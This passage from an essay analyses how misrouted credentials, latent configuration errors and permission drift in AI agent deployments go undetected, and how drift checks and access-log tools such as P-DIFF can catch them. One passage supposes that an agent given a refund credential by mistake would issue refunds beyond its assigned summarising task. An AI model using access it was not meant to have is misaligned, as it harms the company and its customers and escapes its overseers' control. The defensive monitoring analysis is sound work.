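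The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but there are good reasons to doubt this. The 100 tasks a day are similar requests that go through the same row of the routing table to the same agent, and the same few people probably read the results. If one summary gives a reader no reason to suspect a problem, the next 499 probably won't either. Readers can also get used to an oddity within a few days.

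Differences between faults also matter. If nine faults in ten are fairly conspicuous and last half a day on average, while the rest last about 45 days, the overall average is still roughly five days. Under the independent model, a fault that has already lasted five days should last another five on average, because past silence has no bearing on the next task. In the mixed case, nearly every fault still undetected after five days is of the slow kind and will last another 45 days on average.

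Some checks don't depend on the number of tasks. If an accountant reconciles refunds at the end of each month and always catches the discrepancy, a fault that begins on a random day lasts about 15 days on average, whether it affects ten tasks a day or 1,000. If each task instead gave someone an independent chance to notice the fault, doubling the traffic would halve the average time to detection. A company with enough past incidents could compare busy routes with quiet ones to see which pattern fits better. Until someone does, 1 in 500 is best read as five days converted into a rate per task, not as an estimate of how observant people are.

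### Is an unused permission harmless?

One objection is that an over-grant does no damage until someone uses it. If the summarising agent never issues a refund, the company has lost nothing, and it hardly matters how long the stray credential goes unnoticed. This objection has some force for people, because most employees who could open a folder they have no business with never try. Saltzer and Schroeder used much the same fact about normal use to explain why such errors stay hidden.

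An agent may be more likely than an employee to use a permission it was given by mistake. An employee usually knows which parts of the job belong to someone else, while an agent chooses its next step from the actions available to it. A misrouted agent may therefore use its extra permission at once, in the course of ordinary work and without any attacker. Summarising a refund dispute is especially risky for an agent with a write credential, because the text may well indicate that the customer is owed money, and paying it could look like the natural way to finish the task.

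Even if *q* were one in a thousand, the chance of at least one unauthorised refund would be about 10% on the first day and 39% within five days. At 2.7%, it would be 94% by the end of the first day. At either rate, it would be unwise to leave the credential in place on the assumption that no agent will use it.

The first use of a mistaken permission may not draw a complaint either, since a customer who wanted the refund won't report it. The objection is stronger for permissions tied to rare operations, such as a year-end write-off, which no agent may attempt for months.

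## Why do some wrong settings stay hidden until they are used?

If the imaginary company has given the wrong agent permission to make year-end write-offs, the mistake has no effect until December. Someone could test the system thoroughly in June and still miss it if the tests didn't include a write-off. Engineers call this a latent error, a wrong setting that has no effect until a rarely used function relies on it. Research on ordinary server software shows how such an error can last for weeks under competent administrators. Latent errors account for only some misrouting faults, and the summarising agent's stray credential isn't one of them.

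### From start-up to first use

A server program reads its configuration file when it starts. It needs some values immediately, such as the network port it listens on, and if one of those is wrong, the program usually fails while the administrator is still at the keyboard. It stores the other values for later. If it doesn't check them, it can start and serve users normally with a wrong value, and the error appears only when something calls the function that needs that value, which may be days or months later.

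*Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which the `diskd_program` setting in Squid, a widely used web proxy, pointed to a file that did not exist. Squid uses that file only when it rotates its logs, which means closing the current log file and starting a new one, so the server ran for days without trouble. When a log rotation came due, the system went down for more than seven hours. Diagnosis took 48 hours and involved 26 rounds of questions, five collections of logs and traces, and two incorrect patches. Squid's developers later added a start-up check that the file exists, but it doesn't cover the file's type or permissions, so a different mistake in the same setting can still pass the check.

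Latent errors often affect the parts of a system that handle recovery from failures. HDFS, a file system spread over many machines, depends on one machine called the NameNode, and a standby can take over if that machine fails. During the takeover, HDFS reads a timeout and the location of a key file from its settings. The version that Xu, Jin and colleagues examined did not check either setting beforehand. A typo in the timeout would therefore have no effect until the NameNode failed. The takeover would then fail too, making the whole file system unavailable.

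In another of their cases, the software's error handling kept the problem going. A working directory for MapReduce, which processes large datasets across many machines, belonged to the wrong owner. The program didn't use the directory until a job ran. Each affected machine then hit an error, logged that it was retrying, and tried again. The setting on disk was still wrong, so the loop never ended. The user reported that some tasks never started and asked that the program check its access to the directory at start-up.

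Records from a large American storage company, which the paper calls COMP-A, suggest that latent errors do more damage than others. Latent errors made up 47.6% of customers' configuration issues but 75% of the severe ones, which implies that they were about 3.3 times as likely as non-latent errors to be severe. They also took about four times as long to diagnose at the median, but only 31% longer on average. This is probably partly because a recovery setting comes into use only when something else has already broken. The time between the edit and the failure may also matter, since an administrator whose program crashes right after an edit knows where to look. The records cover only latent errors that had already caused a problem.

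### How many settings are exposed

Xu, Jin and colleagues read the source code of six widely used systems by hand to find out how vulnerable mature software is to latent errors. For the 182 settings that control reliability features, such as backup, recovery and error logging, they compared the code that checked each setting at start-up with the code that later used it. Where a wrong value seemed able to pass the start-up checks, they entered one, started the system and triggered the event that needed the setting. For HDFS, they killed the active NameNode and watched whether the standby took over.

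| System | Reliability settings studied | No start-up check | Not used at start-up | Open to latent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS (file system) | 44 | 41 (93.2%) | 17 (38.6%) | 17 (38.6%) |
| YARN (data processing) | 35 | 29 (82.9%) | 9 (25.7%) | 9 (25.7%) |
| HBase (database) | 25 | 18 (72.0%) | 3 (12.0%) | 3 (12.0%) |
| Apache (web server) | 14 | 4 (28.6%) | 4 (28.6%) | 3 (21.4%) |
| Squid (web proxy) | 21 | 9 (42.9%) | 4 (19.0%) | 3 (14.3%) |
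| MySQL (database) | 43 | 6 (14.0%) | 6 (14.0%) | 2 (4.7%) |
| All six | 182 | 107 (58.8%) | 43 (23.6%) | 37 (20.3%) |

Between 14.0% and 93.2% of the settings had no start-up check, but only 4.7% to 38.6% were open to latent errors. The second range is much lower because programs use many unchecked settings while starting, and using a value also tests it. Trying to open a file, for example, reveals whether it exists. HBase left 72.0% of its settings unchecked but used most of them during start-up. All six systems open their error logs at start-up instead of waiting for the first error, so a problem with the log file appears early, whether or not that was the purpose.

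A check at start-up can miss a wrong setting if it tests only some of what the program needs. Apache checked at start-up that the path for its crash records was an existing directory, but not that the running program had permission to enter it. An administrator could set the wrong permission and learn of it only after a crash, when the record they needed was missing.

Administrators are unlikely to find these errors by testing. According to Xu, Jin and colleagues, administrators typically start the system, run a few small workloads and see how it behaves, partly because they don't know when the program uses each value. To test a takeover properly, they would have to break something on purpose. The mistakes can be trivial. Xu, Jin and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which 42% of the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents were obvious ones, such as typos.

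The percentages measure how many settings could hold a wrong value unnoticed, not how many did in live systems. The researchers picked reliability settings because they expected latent errors there, so the rate across all settings may well be lower. The software is also a decade old, and developers had already confirmed or fixed 11 of the 37 exposed settings by the time the paper came out. With the paper, the team released PCheck, a tool that tests such settings at start-up.

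### What broader studies of misconfiguration add

Latent errors are one kind of configuration error. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source programs. Mistakes in setting parameters accounted for 70.0% to 85.5% of cases, depending on the system. Of those mistakes, 38.1% to 53.7% broke a rule about format or allowed values, which a program can check. The rest, roughly half, were legal but wrong values.

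A mistaken row in a routing table would usually contain only legal values. The agent exists, the credential is valid, and the two may be correctly paired for some other task. A start-up check like the one Squid's developers added would not catch the mistake.

In their conference slides, Yin and colleagues report that when a wrong setting caused trouble, the system pinpointed the cause in only 7.2% to 15.5% of cases and failed quietly in 22.6% to 26.7%. Explicit messages shortened diagnosis considerably, but misleading ones could make it take longer than having no message. The sample contains only errors that users reported and someone resolved, so the true share of quiet failures is probably higher.

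Some of the errors were conflicts between settings. In one example from the slides, the web language PHP could keep up to 400 database connections open, while MySQL accepted only 300. Each number is acceptable alone, but the study counts the combination as illegal because PHP's limit should not exceed MySQL's. A quiet site would presumably run well for months, until enough visitors arrived at once. Inconsistencies between values accounted for 12.2% to 29.7% of parameter mistakes. Of all the misconfigurations, 21.7% to 57.3% involved settings outside the system being studied, some of them on other machines.

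Researchers who later sorted 772 real cases from forums and issue trackers found four root causes. In 272 cases, a resource that the software needed, such as a file or a port, was unavailable. In 259 the user misunderstood what a setting did, in 171 the settings broke a constraint, and in 100 the components were incompatible. These add up to 802, so either some cases were counted twice or one of the totals is wrong. The misunderstandings matter most for explaining why wrong settings stay hidden, because in 112 of the 259 the software did something other than what the user wanted without a crash or any other obvious symptom.

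Several of the 2011 findings have held up reasonably well. The later group also found many quiet failures, though the two studies count them differently, and it put constraints that span several components in a separate category. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) reports the same weakness in payment pipelines, chains of programs that must process each payment exactly once. In its worked example, the pipeline as a whole fails review even though every file passes. The safe value for one timeout depends on how long a failed job stays down, which depends on who is on call and whether the alert goes out in the afternoon or at 3 a.m. A timeout that is long enough for every short outage can therefore still be too short for the first long one.

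Automated checking has improved since 2011 but still has gaps. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (Zhang, Paul and colleagues, 2025) sorted 719 defects in Kubernetes settings into 15 categories. Eight public tools could detect defects in only eight of the categories. The researchers wrote a checker for two of the others and found 26 previously unknown defects.

The figures on start-up checks have less support because none of these later studies repeated the measurement. The 2011 and 2016 papers also share two authors, and both draw on a storage company labeled COMP-A, presumably the same one. The basic pattern does persist, as several outages in 2025 showed.

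### Thirty-eight quiet days at Cloudflare

A routing mistake at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, is a well-documented recent example. The company also runs 1.1.1.1, a public service that looks up internet addresses. On 6 June 2025, while preparing routes for a service that was not yet in use, Cloudflare accidentally included the address ranges of 1.1.1.1. Nothing changed for users, so no alert fired. The error stayed in the production network for 38 days, until it led to an outage on 14 July.

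This case resembles misrouting more closely than the Squid case does, because the mistake assigned one service's addresses to another service's routes. But users lost something they relied on once the mistake took effect, whereas a misrouted permission might take effect without anyone losing anything.

Faulty code can stay hidden until it is used, just as a wrong setting can. According to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google began releasing a new feature for checking usage quotas, region by region, on 29 May 2025. The faulty part of the code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. On 12 June, two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. It spread worldwide within seconds, and the programs that read it crashed. Google said in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* that it would have caught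 the problem in staging, a rehearsal environment, if it had put the feature behind a switch that enables it gradually.

Another Cloudflare fault stayed hidden far longer. The company has an emergency switch for turning off individual traffic rules, but it had never used it on one type of rule. When it did, the program failed because of a simple coding error that had been there for many years.

### Seldom-used parts of an agent deployment

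None of this research covered AI agents, so what follows is an inference from how ordinary software behaves. Agent deployments also have parts that run only when something unusual happens, and someone has to choose an agent, a role and a credential for each part.

| Part | When it runs | A wrong setting that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback model | The usual model is down or too slow | The replacement runs under an administrator's role |
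| Escalation agent | An ordinary agent gives up on a case | Cases about refunds go to an agent that handles account closures |
| Error handler | A tool call fails | The retry uses a shared credential with wider access |
| Approval route | A task exceeds a limit, such as a large refund | The request goes to an agent that can approve it, not to a person |

The strongest evidence concerns error handlers. It Will Never Work in Theory's *simple testing can prevent most critical failures* (2014) summarises a study of around 200 failures in distributed systems, including Hadoop and Redis. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had correctly signalled a minor error and then handled it wrongly. The study covers code rather than settings, and only failures bad enough for someone to report, but it suggests that developers often get error handling wrong and do little to test it.

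AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. Around 2001 its shopping site began to show delivery times, which each web server fetched from a local cache, a store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server's fallback was to query the main database directly. This worked for some months, until the caches all failed at about the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, which took down the website and Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide. Gabrielson writes that bugs in such fallbacks can take months or years to appear, by which time the engineers who wrote them have probably forgotten how they work.

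Squid, HDFS and Amazon's database all failed visibly when the wrong setting was first used, or soon after. A fallback route that grants too much privilege would still let the task finish, so even its first use could go unnoticed.

### A route used once in 50,000 tasks

Suppose the company has a fallback route for refunds, used when the refund agent doesn't respond. An engineer has attached the wrong credential to it, one that can also change customers' bank details. One task in 50,000 takes this route, so at 10,000 tasks a day, the first use comes after five days on average.

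If the uses are independent, the chance that at least one has occurred within *t* days is 1 − e^(−0.2*t*), which reaches 50% after about three and a half days and 95% after 15. Until the first use, a monitor that watches only what agents do has no wrong action to detect, though a person could still find the credential by reading the settings.

The first use reveals the fault only if somebody notices it. If people notice one use in five, noticed uses occur at a rate of 0.04 a day, and the fault goes undetected for 25 days on average. Only the first five of those days are latency in the strict sense. For the remaining 20, the route is already in use, and an average of four uses go unnoticed before somebody spots the problem. About one such fault in 11 would still be undetected after 60 days.

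The delay is longer when traffic is low. A company with 1,000 tasks a day and the same settings would wait 50 days on average for the first use and 250 days for the first use that somebody noticed. A company with a small deployment could easily retire the route before anyone found out it was wrong.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because fallbacks tend to run in bursts. When a model provider has an outage, many tasks switch over together, much as Amazon's caches failed together. Suppose an outage occurs every 100 days on average and sends 20 refund tasks down the fallback route. The route still handles one task in 50,000, but the average wait for its first use is now 100 days instead of five. If each use has the same one-in-five chance of being noticed, the chance that someone notices at least one of the 20 is almost 99%. The wrong setting therefore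 goes unnoticed for about 101 days on average, nearly all of it latency.

If a system must have a fallback, Gabrielson advises running it all the time, for instance by choosing at random between its answers and those of the main route. The company would then first use the fallback within minutes rather than days, which would quickly expose a missing file or a mistyped timeout. A wrong credential that lets the refund go through would still go unnoticed unless somebody also compared it with the one the task called for. Running a route with too much permission more often also gives the agent more opportunities to misuse that permission.

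### When the fault acts at once

The stray credential in the running example has almost no latency. The row the engineer edited handles 100 tasks a day, so the first summary request with the refund agent's credential attached goes out, on average, about 14 minutes after the edit. If nobody notices for five days, latency accounts for only those 14 minutes of the delay.

The summarising agent's wrong setting takes effect with the first task. From then on, anyone who compared the credential with the job could see that they didn't match, even if the agent took days to use its permission to issue a refund. With a latent fault in a fallback route, there would be no such task to check until the route was used.

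Wu's unfiltered component, which ran for five days, is like the running example because the system was using its fallback the whole time. Its duration matches the average wait calculated above only by coincidence. Wu describes the duration of a silent failure as a measure of "observational distance", the distance between the faulty mechanism and anyone or anything that observes it. On that view, a busy route that nobody inspects can hide a fault just as well as an idle one.

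A company investigating a misrouting fault can tell the two explanations apart using three dates: when someone made the change, when a task first used the changed setting, and when a person found out. Nearly all of the delay at Cloudflare came before the setting took effect, while in the running example it comes afterwards. The routing table's history provides the first date and the incident report provides the last, but finding the second requires a log of the route and credential each task used. Without that log, an engineer who finds a bad credential on a fallback route after a month can't tell whether any task has used it.

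## How do permissions drift, and can the drift be detected?

An agent's permissions can go wrong even if nobody enters a wrong setting. An engineer may grant extra access during an emergency and forget to withdraw it, or a team may stop using an agent and leave its key active. Engineers call this configuration drift, a growing difference between the settings a company has declared and the settings in force.

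A program can detect drift within minutes by comparing the declared settings with the live ones. It can also work out from access logs who can do what, and raise an alert when that changes. In the imaginary company's setup, neither method would be likely to catch the summarising agent's stray credential. The comparison would find no difference because the engineer edited the declaration itself, and the logs would show a credential that has always been able to issue refunds.

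### How the settings come apart

Many companies describe their servers, networks and access rules in files, and a program such as Terraform creates or changes the real resources to match. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. The files stay accurate only if everyone makes changes through them.

Engineers often have good reasons to change cloud settings directly instead of editing the code that defines them. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, draw three from interviews with a major cloud provider. During an outage, changing a setting directly is faster than editing code. Engineers tuning performance try many values and don't want to deploy code for each one. Engineers debugging a live system turn on extra logging temporarily. All of these changes may be right at the time, and drift begins when nobody undoes them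 or copies them into the code.

*Robotron*, a 2016 account of the system that manages Facebook's network, gives similar reasons. Engineers configured devices by hand because the system had bugs, because they didn't know it well, or because they urgently needed a change it didn't support. These manual changes often caused problems, including unexpected outages. Facebook still chose not to block them because engineers needed a fallback in emergencies.

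Access granted for an emergency can stay in place after the emergency ends. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) describes "privilege creep", in which people and programs accumulate permissions they no longer need, and attributes it to permissions being easier to grant than to revoke. Someone who still needs the access may also complain when it is revoked. Organisations often give agents broad access at first on purpose. In Zorz's article, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says organisations plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". These explanations are plausible, but neither source measures how many temporary grants become permanent.

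Drift can also begin during deployment. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bug in the deployment software can apply permissions to only some of the services that should have them. Delaying a deployment can cause problems too. At Facebook, one engineer prepared new settings for some network switches but did not deploy them. A few days later, a colleague changed the design those settings depended on. The first engineer, unaware of the change, deployed the old settings a week later and cut off several racks of servers. Deploying an old permissions file could similarly restore access that someone had removed.

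Agents that a company no longer uses may keep their access. In *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Of all the agents, 19% used keys or tokens that never expire. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start in response to an unsigned request from outside the organisation. Arrakis's chief executive says nobody removes anything because in most companies nobody owns the agent.

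Some of these agents run only once a month or once a quarter, so the 60-day figure probably includes many that are still in use. The 180-day figure is better evidence of abandonment, but it would still include an agent that handles year-end write-offs. The agents belong to one security company's customers, who may not be typical.

### How common is drift?

Nobody seems to have measured how often permissions drift across a representative sample of live systems. The available numbers come from surveys by companies that sell drift detection and from experiments in which researchers created the drift.

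In Firefly's *The agentic era widened IaC's maturity gap* (2026), 48% of infrastructure teams said they changed production systems outside their code several times a week, and 35% of respondents linked drift to multiple costly incidents in the past year. One in five had no process for detecting or correcting drift, and only 7% could correct it automatically in under an hour. Firefly sells a product for managing drift, and its summary gives no sample size. The questions cover every kind of setting, so we don't know what share of these changes affected permissions.

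The Chief I/O's *Why you should take care of infrastructure drift* previews, without percentages, what the developers of driftctl, a free drift-detection tool, found when they looked at more than 100 teams. Two of the most common causes of drift were manual changes that nobody copied into the code and changes made in one environment but not the others. The developers were more surprised by how often scripts and applications changed settings directly through a cloud provider's interface. One person suddenly lost access to Microsoft's Azure cloud because a default authentication setting had changed from true to false.

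Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, ran a controlled test of tfdrift, a program that ranks drift by severity. The test environment had 847 resources spread across more than 150 Terraform workspaces, which are separately managed groups of resources. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes: 34 from automatic scaling, 11 operational changes, nine changes to labels and similar metadata, and eight that affected security. Terraform's own comparison flagged all 62. Keeping only the two highest severity levels reduced the number of alerts to 17, which included seven of the eight security changes. The paper gives that share as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%.

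The program ranks any change to an access policy as critical, so a filter like this should keep most alerts about permissions, although eight security changes are too few to give a reliable rate. Bhagvanthakur's finding about failed scans may matter more in practice. At first, 80% of the workspaces could not be scanned because files containing their variables were missing, though 85% of scans succeeded once the program learned to find these files automatically. A company that scheduled scans without checking that they finished could believe it was monitoring all its workspaces while covering only a fifth of them.

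### What agents add

An agent's live permissions can match its declared role and still exceed what its current task requires. At 10,000 tasks a day, a daily comparison with the declared role checks one set of permissions for all of those tasks, even though the assignments differ.

Agents can also gain tools while the system is running. Many agents get their tools from servers that use MCP, the standard used in Asana's faulty release, and whoever runs a server can change the list of tools it supplies. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected the version histories of 515 MCP servers and found that developers add tools, remove them, replace them with new implementations and rewrite their descriptions. Suppose the summarising agent reads disputes through such a server and has no tool list of its own to restrict it. If the server's operator adds a tool for issuing refunds, the agent may be able to use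 it even though no one at the company has edited a setting.

The company could not look up the old tool list in the public registry of MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. To detect a new tool, the company would have to save its own copy of the list when it approved the server.

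Most registry entries seem fairly stable. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry for 89 days from 30 April 2026 and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their entry. But a server's tools can change while its entry stays the same. The registry also grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers in that time, which means many servers had been listed for only a short time.

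A tool's behaviour can change even when its version number does not. *ProbeID* (2026) tested MCP tools by sending them the same requests repeatedly over 77 days. Seven tools drifted because of changes on the service side, while the pinned version stayed the same. Pinning a version keeps a program on one fixed release, but gives no protection when the program calls a remote service that someone else updates.

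The researchers left three other tools out of their count. One lists the directories that a file server may access, and its output changed because the researchers' own machine had changed. Excluding it made sense in a study of how tools drift, but a company checking its agents' permissions would want to know about such a change, since the same tool could now reach different files.

Agents may also cause drift. In Firefly's survey, 46% of teams were using AI for infrastructure automation in production or advanced pilots. An agent that can call a cloud provider's interface can change settings without touching the code, as the scripts in the driftctl study did.

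### Comparing declared settings with live ones

Software that compares declared and live settings is already in wide use. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) describes Argo CD, a Kubernetes tool that continuously compares a running system's settings with the ones its team keeps in a version-controlled repository. At Facebook, a network device sent a log message when someone changed it. The message triggered a job that fetched the device's current settings, compared them with an approved copy and alerted engineers to any difference. Facebook typically detected a change within minutes.

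Wu built a similar program after a scheduled job on the personal assistant, which was supposed to produce a daily analysis, failed to run. The job's code was finished, tested and on the live machine, and the job was on the assistant's list. The last step was to add a line to the crontab, the file that lists when the computer should run each job. That step depended on somebody remembering it, and nobody did.

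Three smaller faults hid the omission. A pre-release check searched for only one of the two warnings that could have revealed the missing line. A helper program that edited the crontab didn't verify that its edit had succeeded, and its entry count was too lax to expose a rejected edit. And because the job never ran, it left no log.

Wu's remedy was a program that compares the declared lists of jobs, model providers and services with what is actually running. It runs at each daily audit. For each list, the program at first only raises alerts. It then moves to dry runs, which show the changes it would make, and begins making them automatically after a week without drift. A job that someone had declared but never scheduled should then turn up at the next audit.

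Because the audit program could change the system as well as inspect it, a bug led to duplicate crontab entries three times. Wu then restricted the audit to dry runs and adopted a rule that an audit must never change what it examines.

Automatic synchronisation could also undo a correction to permissions. Suppose someone at the imaginary company notices the stray credential and removes it from the summarising agent by hand. If the routing table still assigns the credential to that agent, a program that makes the live system match the table would give it back.

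The opposite approach, changing the declaration to match the live system, is also risky. Yang, Guan and colleagues built NSync, which reads a cloud provider's audit log, uses a language model to infer what an engineer meant to change, and writes that change into the Terraform files. In tests on 372 artificial cases of drift in five projects, NSync produced a correct update on the first attempt in 80% of cases and within three attempts in 97%, compared with 49% and 71% for a general-purpose agent. It is designed for valid changes that engineers forgot to record. If an administrator widened a role and forgot about it, a tool like this could write the wider role into the Terraform files, and it would then not show up as drift in later comparisons.

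### What a comparison can miss

Yang, Guan and colleagues point out that Terraform detects changes to resources it manages but does not discover resources that people create in other ways. A comparison might therefore miss an agent that someone set up by hand. Audit logs help because they record changes however someone makes them.

A comparison that runs once a day finds a lasting difference after 12 hours on average, but it has only a one-in-12 chance of detecting a temporary permission that lasts two hours. Facebook's event-driven check would be better at catching such short-lived changes. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) followed the permissions of accounts that belong to programs in a large Azure system. Some accounts repeatedly returned to the same sets of permissions, and tracking them over time revealed persistent patterns of escalation that a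 single snapshot could not show.

The program must also be able to read the live settings. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. When they made one of the agents' tools return empty text instead of data, a standard agent's success rate at locating faults fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. Their own system, RIVA, must check each property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion. With faulty tools, it succeeded in 50.0% of all tasks on average, against 27.3% for the standard agent. Both used gpt-oss:120b, an older model, so current agents would probably score higher. Still, an empty list of permissions can mean either that an agent has none or that the program failed to read them.

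Even an accurate comparison of the live system with its declaration will miss a mistake in the declaration. In the running example, the declaration is the routing table, and the engineer's edit introduced the mistake there. The live system does what the table specifies, so the comparison passes every day as long as the fault lasts.

Excess permissions of this kind are common in ordinary software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines only when something calls them. It found that 47.7% had permissions they didn't need, and that 18.8% had unnecessary permissions that could let them gain further privileges. Comparing live permissions with declared ones would not detect any of these excess permissions if they had been declared. It also would not detect a dormant agent whose access is still declared.

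Catching the engineer's mistake requires a second record that the same edit does not change. *Live Architecture Models* does this with Archer, a tool that compares a running system with a separate model of how its designers meant it to be deployed. The imaginary company could keep a record of what each agent's job requires, much like Kanchi's record of who has been given what. If that record gave the summarising agent read access only, a program could compare it with the routing table's credential column and find the mismatch the first time it ran.

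Companies may not have such a record. In the survey that Zorz describes, only a quarter of respondents named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any option. Some of the others may still keep a list of permitted actions without regarding it as a main control.

### Inferring the rules from access logs

If a company has no reliable declaration, it can try to infer its access rules from what the system has allowed. Xiang and colleagues built a tool called P-DIFF for this in 2019. It reads access logs in which each entry gives a subject, an object, an action and a result. An entry might record that the summarising agent asked to read a dispute and that the system allowed it. Six of the nine server programs the team looked at logged all four.

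P-DIFF arranges the log entries in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the file in this folder?" and "Is this a request to read?" Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which represents one rule and the requests it covers. P-DIFF's leaves hold the results in time order, so the date of a rule change is visible. In an ordinary decision tree, the leaf holds the proportion of requests that the system allowed, so a rule that changed from refusing to allowing halfway through the log would look like a rule that allows half of its requests.

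P-DIFF counts how often the result changes from one request to the next to decide whether the requests belong under one rule or two. If the results in order are *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, with "allow" and "deny" coded as 0 and 1 in either order, the count is the sum of |*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *y*ᵢ|. P-DIFF splits a group of requests when that lowers the total.

Suppose a log has four requests for two files in the same folder. The system refuses file 1, refuses file 2, allows file 1 and allows file 2. The folder's results change once, from refused to allowed. Separate rules would have one change per file, two in total, so P-DIFF keeps a single rule and reports that the folder became accessible. If the system instead refuses file 1, allows file 1, refuses file 2 and allows file 2, the folder's results change three times. Separate rules reduce that to two, so P-DIFF treats the files separately. An ordinary decision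 tree could not distinguish these cases, because half the requests succeed in both.

P-DIFF compares the result in each new entry with the one its tree predicts. By default, it alerts an administrator only if the system has allowed something it used to refuse, and the administrator then decides whether the change was intended. This default is well suited to over-grants, which rarely draw complaints. P-DIFF can also trace a suspicious request back to the change that made it possible.

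Xiang and colleagues tested P-DIFF on logs from five systems. They trained it on the first 70% of the period each log covered and checked whether it found changes in the rest.

| System | Changes found | False alarms | Responsible change identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 25 of 25 | 0 | 61 of 63 |
| Research centre's website | 16 of 18 | 5 | 53 of 60 |
| University course website | 17 of 18 | 3 | 59 of 60 |
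| Company firewall | 18 of 21 | 4 | 51 of 60 |
| Research group's website | 17 of 17 | 0 | 59 of 60 |
| All five | 93 of 99 | 12 | 283 of 303 |

P-DIFF found between 86% and 100% of the changes, depending on the system, and 89% of the changes it reported were real. It identified the change responsible for a given access in 85% to 98% of cases.

However, only Wikipedia's 25 changes were real. The other four organisations had not kept a history of their access rules, so the researchers generated random rules and changes, then replaced the results in the logs to match. The requests were real, but administrators' actual mistakes may be harder to detect than random changes. P-DIFF also tended to miss changes to things that people rarely used, so it would probably do poorly on a fallback route that handles one task in 50,000.

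### The stray credential in the logs

If the imaginary company ran P-DIFF on its payment service's log, the tool would probably miss the stray credential. The service records the credential as the subject. Before the engineer's edit, the log already shows the service allowing refunds issued with the refund agent's credential. When the summarising agent issues a refund with the same credential, the new entry looks like the old ones. The result doesn't change, so P-DIFF raises no alert, however many unauthorised refunds the agent makes.

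Xiang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for stolen passwords. Someone who logs in with another person's password produces the same kind of log entry as the real user. A misrouted credential looks like a stolen one in a log.

Naming the agent as well as the credential would make the log more useful, but P-DIFF could still miss the fault. Its tree separates agents only when the system treats them differently. If the payment service has never refused a refund request from any agent, P-DIFF has no basis for adding a rule against the summarising agent issuing refunds. P-DIFF also asks an administrator to check requests involving a subject or object it has never encountered, but the summarising agent's name would not trigger this check if the agent already reads payment records every day.

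P-DIFF would work if the log already showed the service refusing a refund to the summarising agent. The first unauthorised refund would then contradict the rule and trigger an alert, but only after the company had paid the money.

The company could find the fault before then with a simpler check that logs which credential goes out with each task and flags any new combination of agent and credential. The first misrouted task would trigger a flag, probably within minutes of the edit.

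Neither check would find a fault that existed when logging began, because nothing would have changed. When P-DIFF traces an access that the system has always allowed, it reports the initial state as the cause. Asana's bug, which appears to date from the first release, might have looked normal for this reason.

### Which agent acted?

Many programs use service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person. If all 12 of the imaginary company's agents share one, every log entry names the same subject. The account also needs all the access that any of the agents needs. Inferring the rules from this log would correctly show that the account may both read disputes and issue refunds, but not which agent ought to do which. Xiang and colleagues state that P-DIFF cannot work with logs that omit the subject, and sharing an account has much the same effect as omitting it.

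Giving every agent its own account solves only part of the problem. Pogorelec reports that some agents in the Arrakis data could pass a task to a second agent that runs under its own credentials. The first agent then receives a result it might not have had permission to produce, although no permission has moved between them. The service's log correctly records the second agent but not where the request came from.

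*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that anyone analysing faults that spread between agents needs to know which agent produced each message and which tool results went into each decision. Tools that record the steps of multi-agent systems, such as llmmas-otel, are starting to appear. For the stray credential, the most useful fields to record would be the agent that made the call, the credential it used and the task it was working on. An accountant who queried a refund could then trace it to the summarising agent without first investigating the refund agent.

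In Zorz's article, 49% of respondents said they could audit every agent action, but many of them probably could not trace a misrouted credential. A respondent could truthfully claim to audit every action even if the records showed only a shared account. Illumio, whose vice-president of industry strategy comments on the results, appears to have sponsored the survey.

### Was the change intended?

Even with a perfect detector of changes, someone would still have to decide which ones were mistakes. P-DIFF's 89% is the share of reported changes that were real, whether or not they were mistakes. In the Wikipedia test, administrators would have had to check 25 changes in 4.2 days, about six a day. These were changes to the protection of individual pages, and most were presumably deliberate.

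New kinds of work make drift harder to detect because they can look like changes in the rules. One November, the research centre in the P-DIFF study moved its website to another server and added many pages. P-DIFF had no information about the new pages, so it reported requests for them as unknown and lost its usual advantage over an ordinary decision tree that month. P-DIFF recovered after retraining. An agent deployment may go through smaller changes of this kind every week as the company adds tools, tasks and agents.

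Retraining takes at most 19 minutes, even on 320 million log entries. But if nobody reviews the new entries first, retraining can make the tool treat a fault as normal. If the imaginary company retrained P-DIFF without that review a week after the engineer's edit, the new tree would treat the summarising agent's use of the refund credential as part of the policy.

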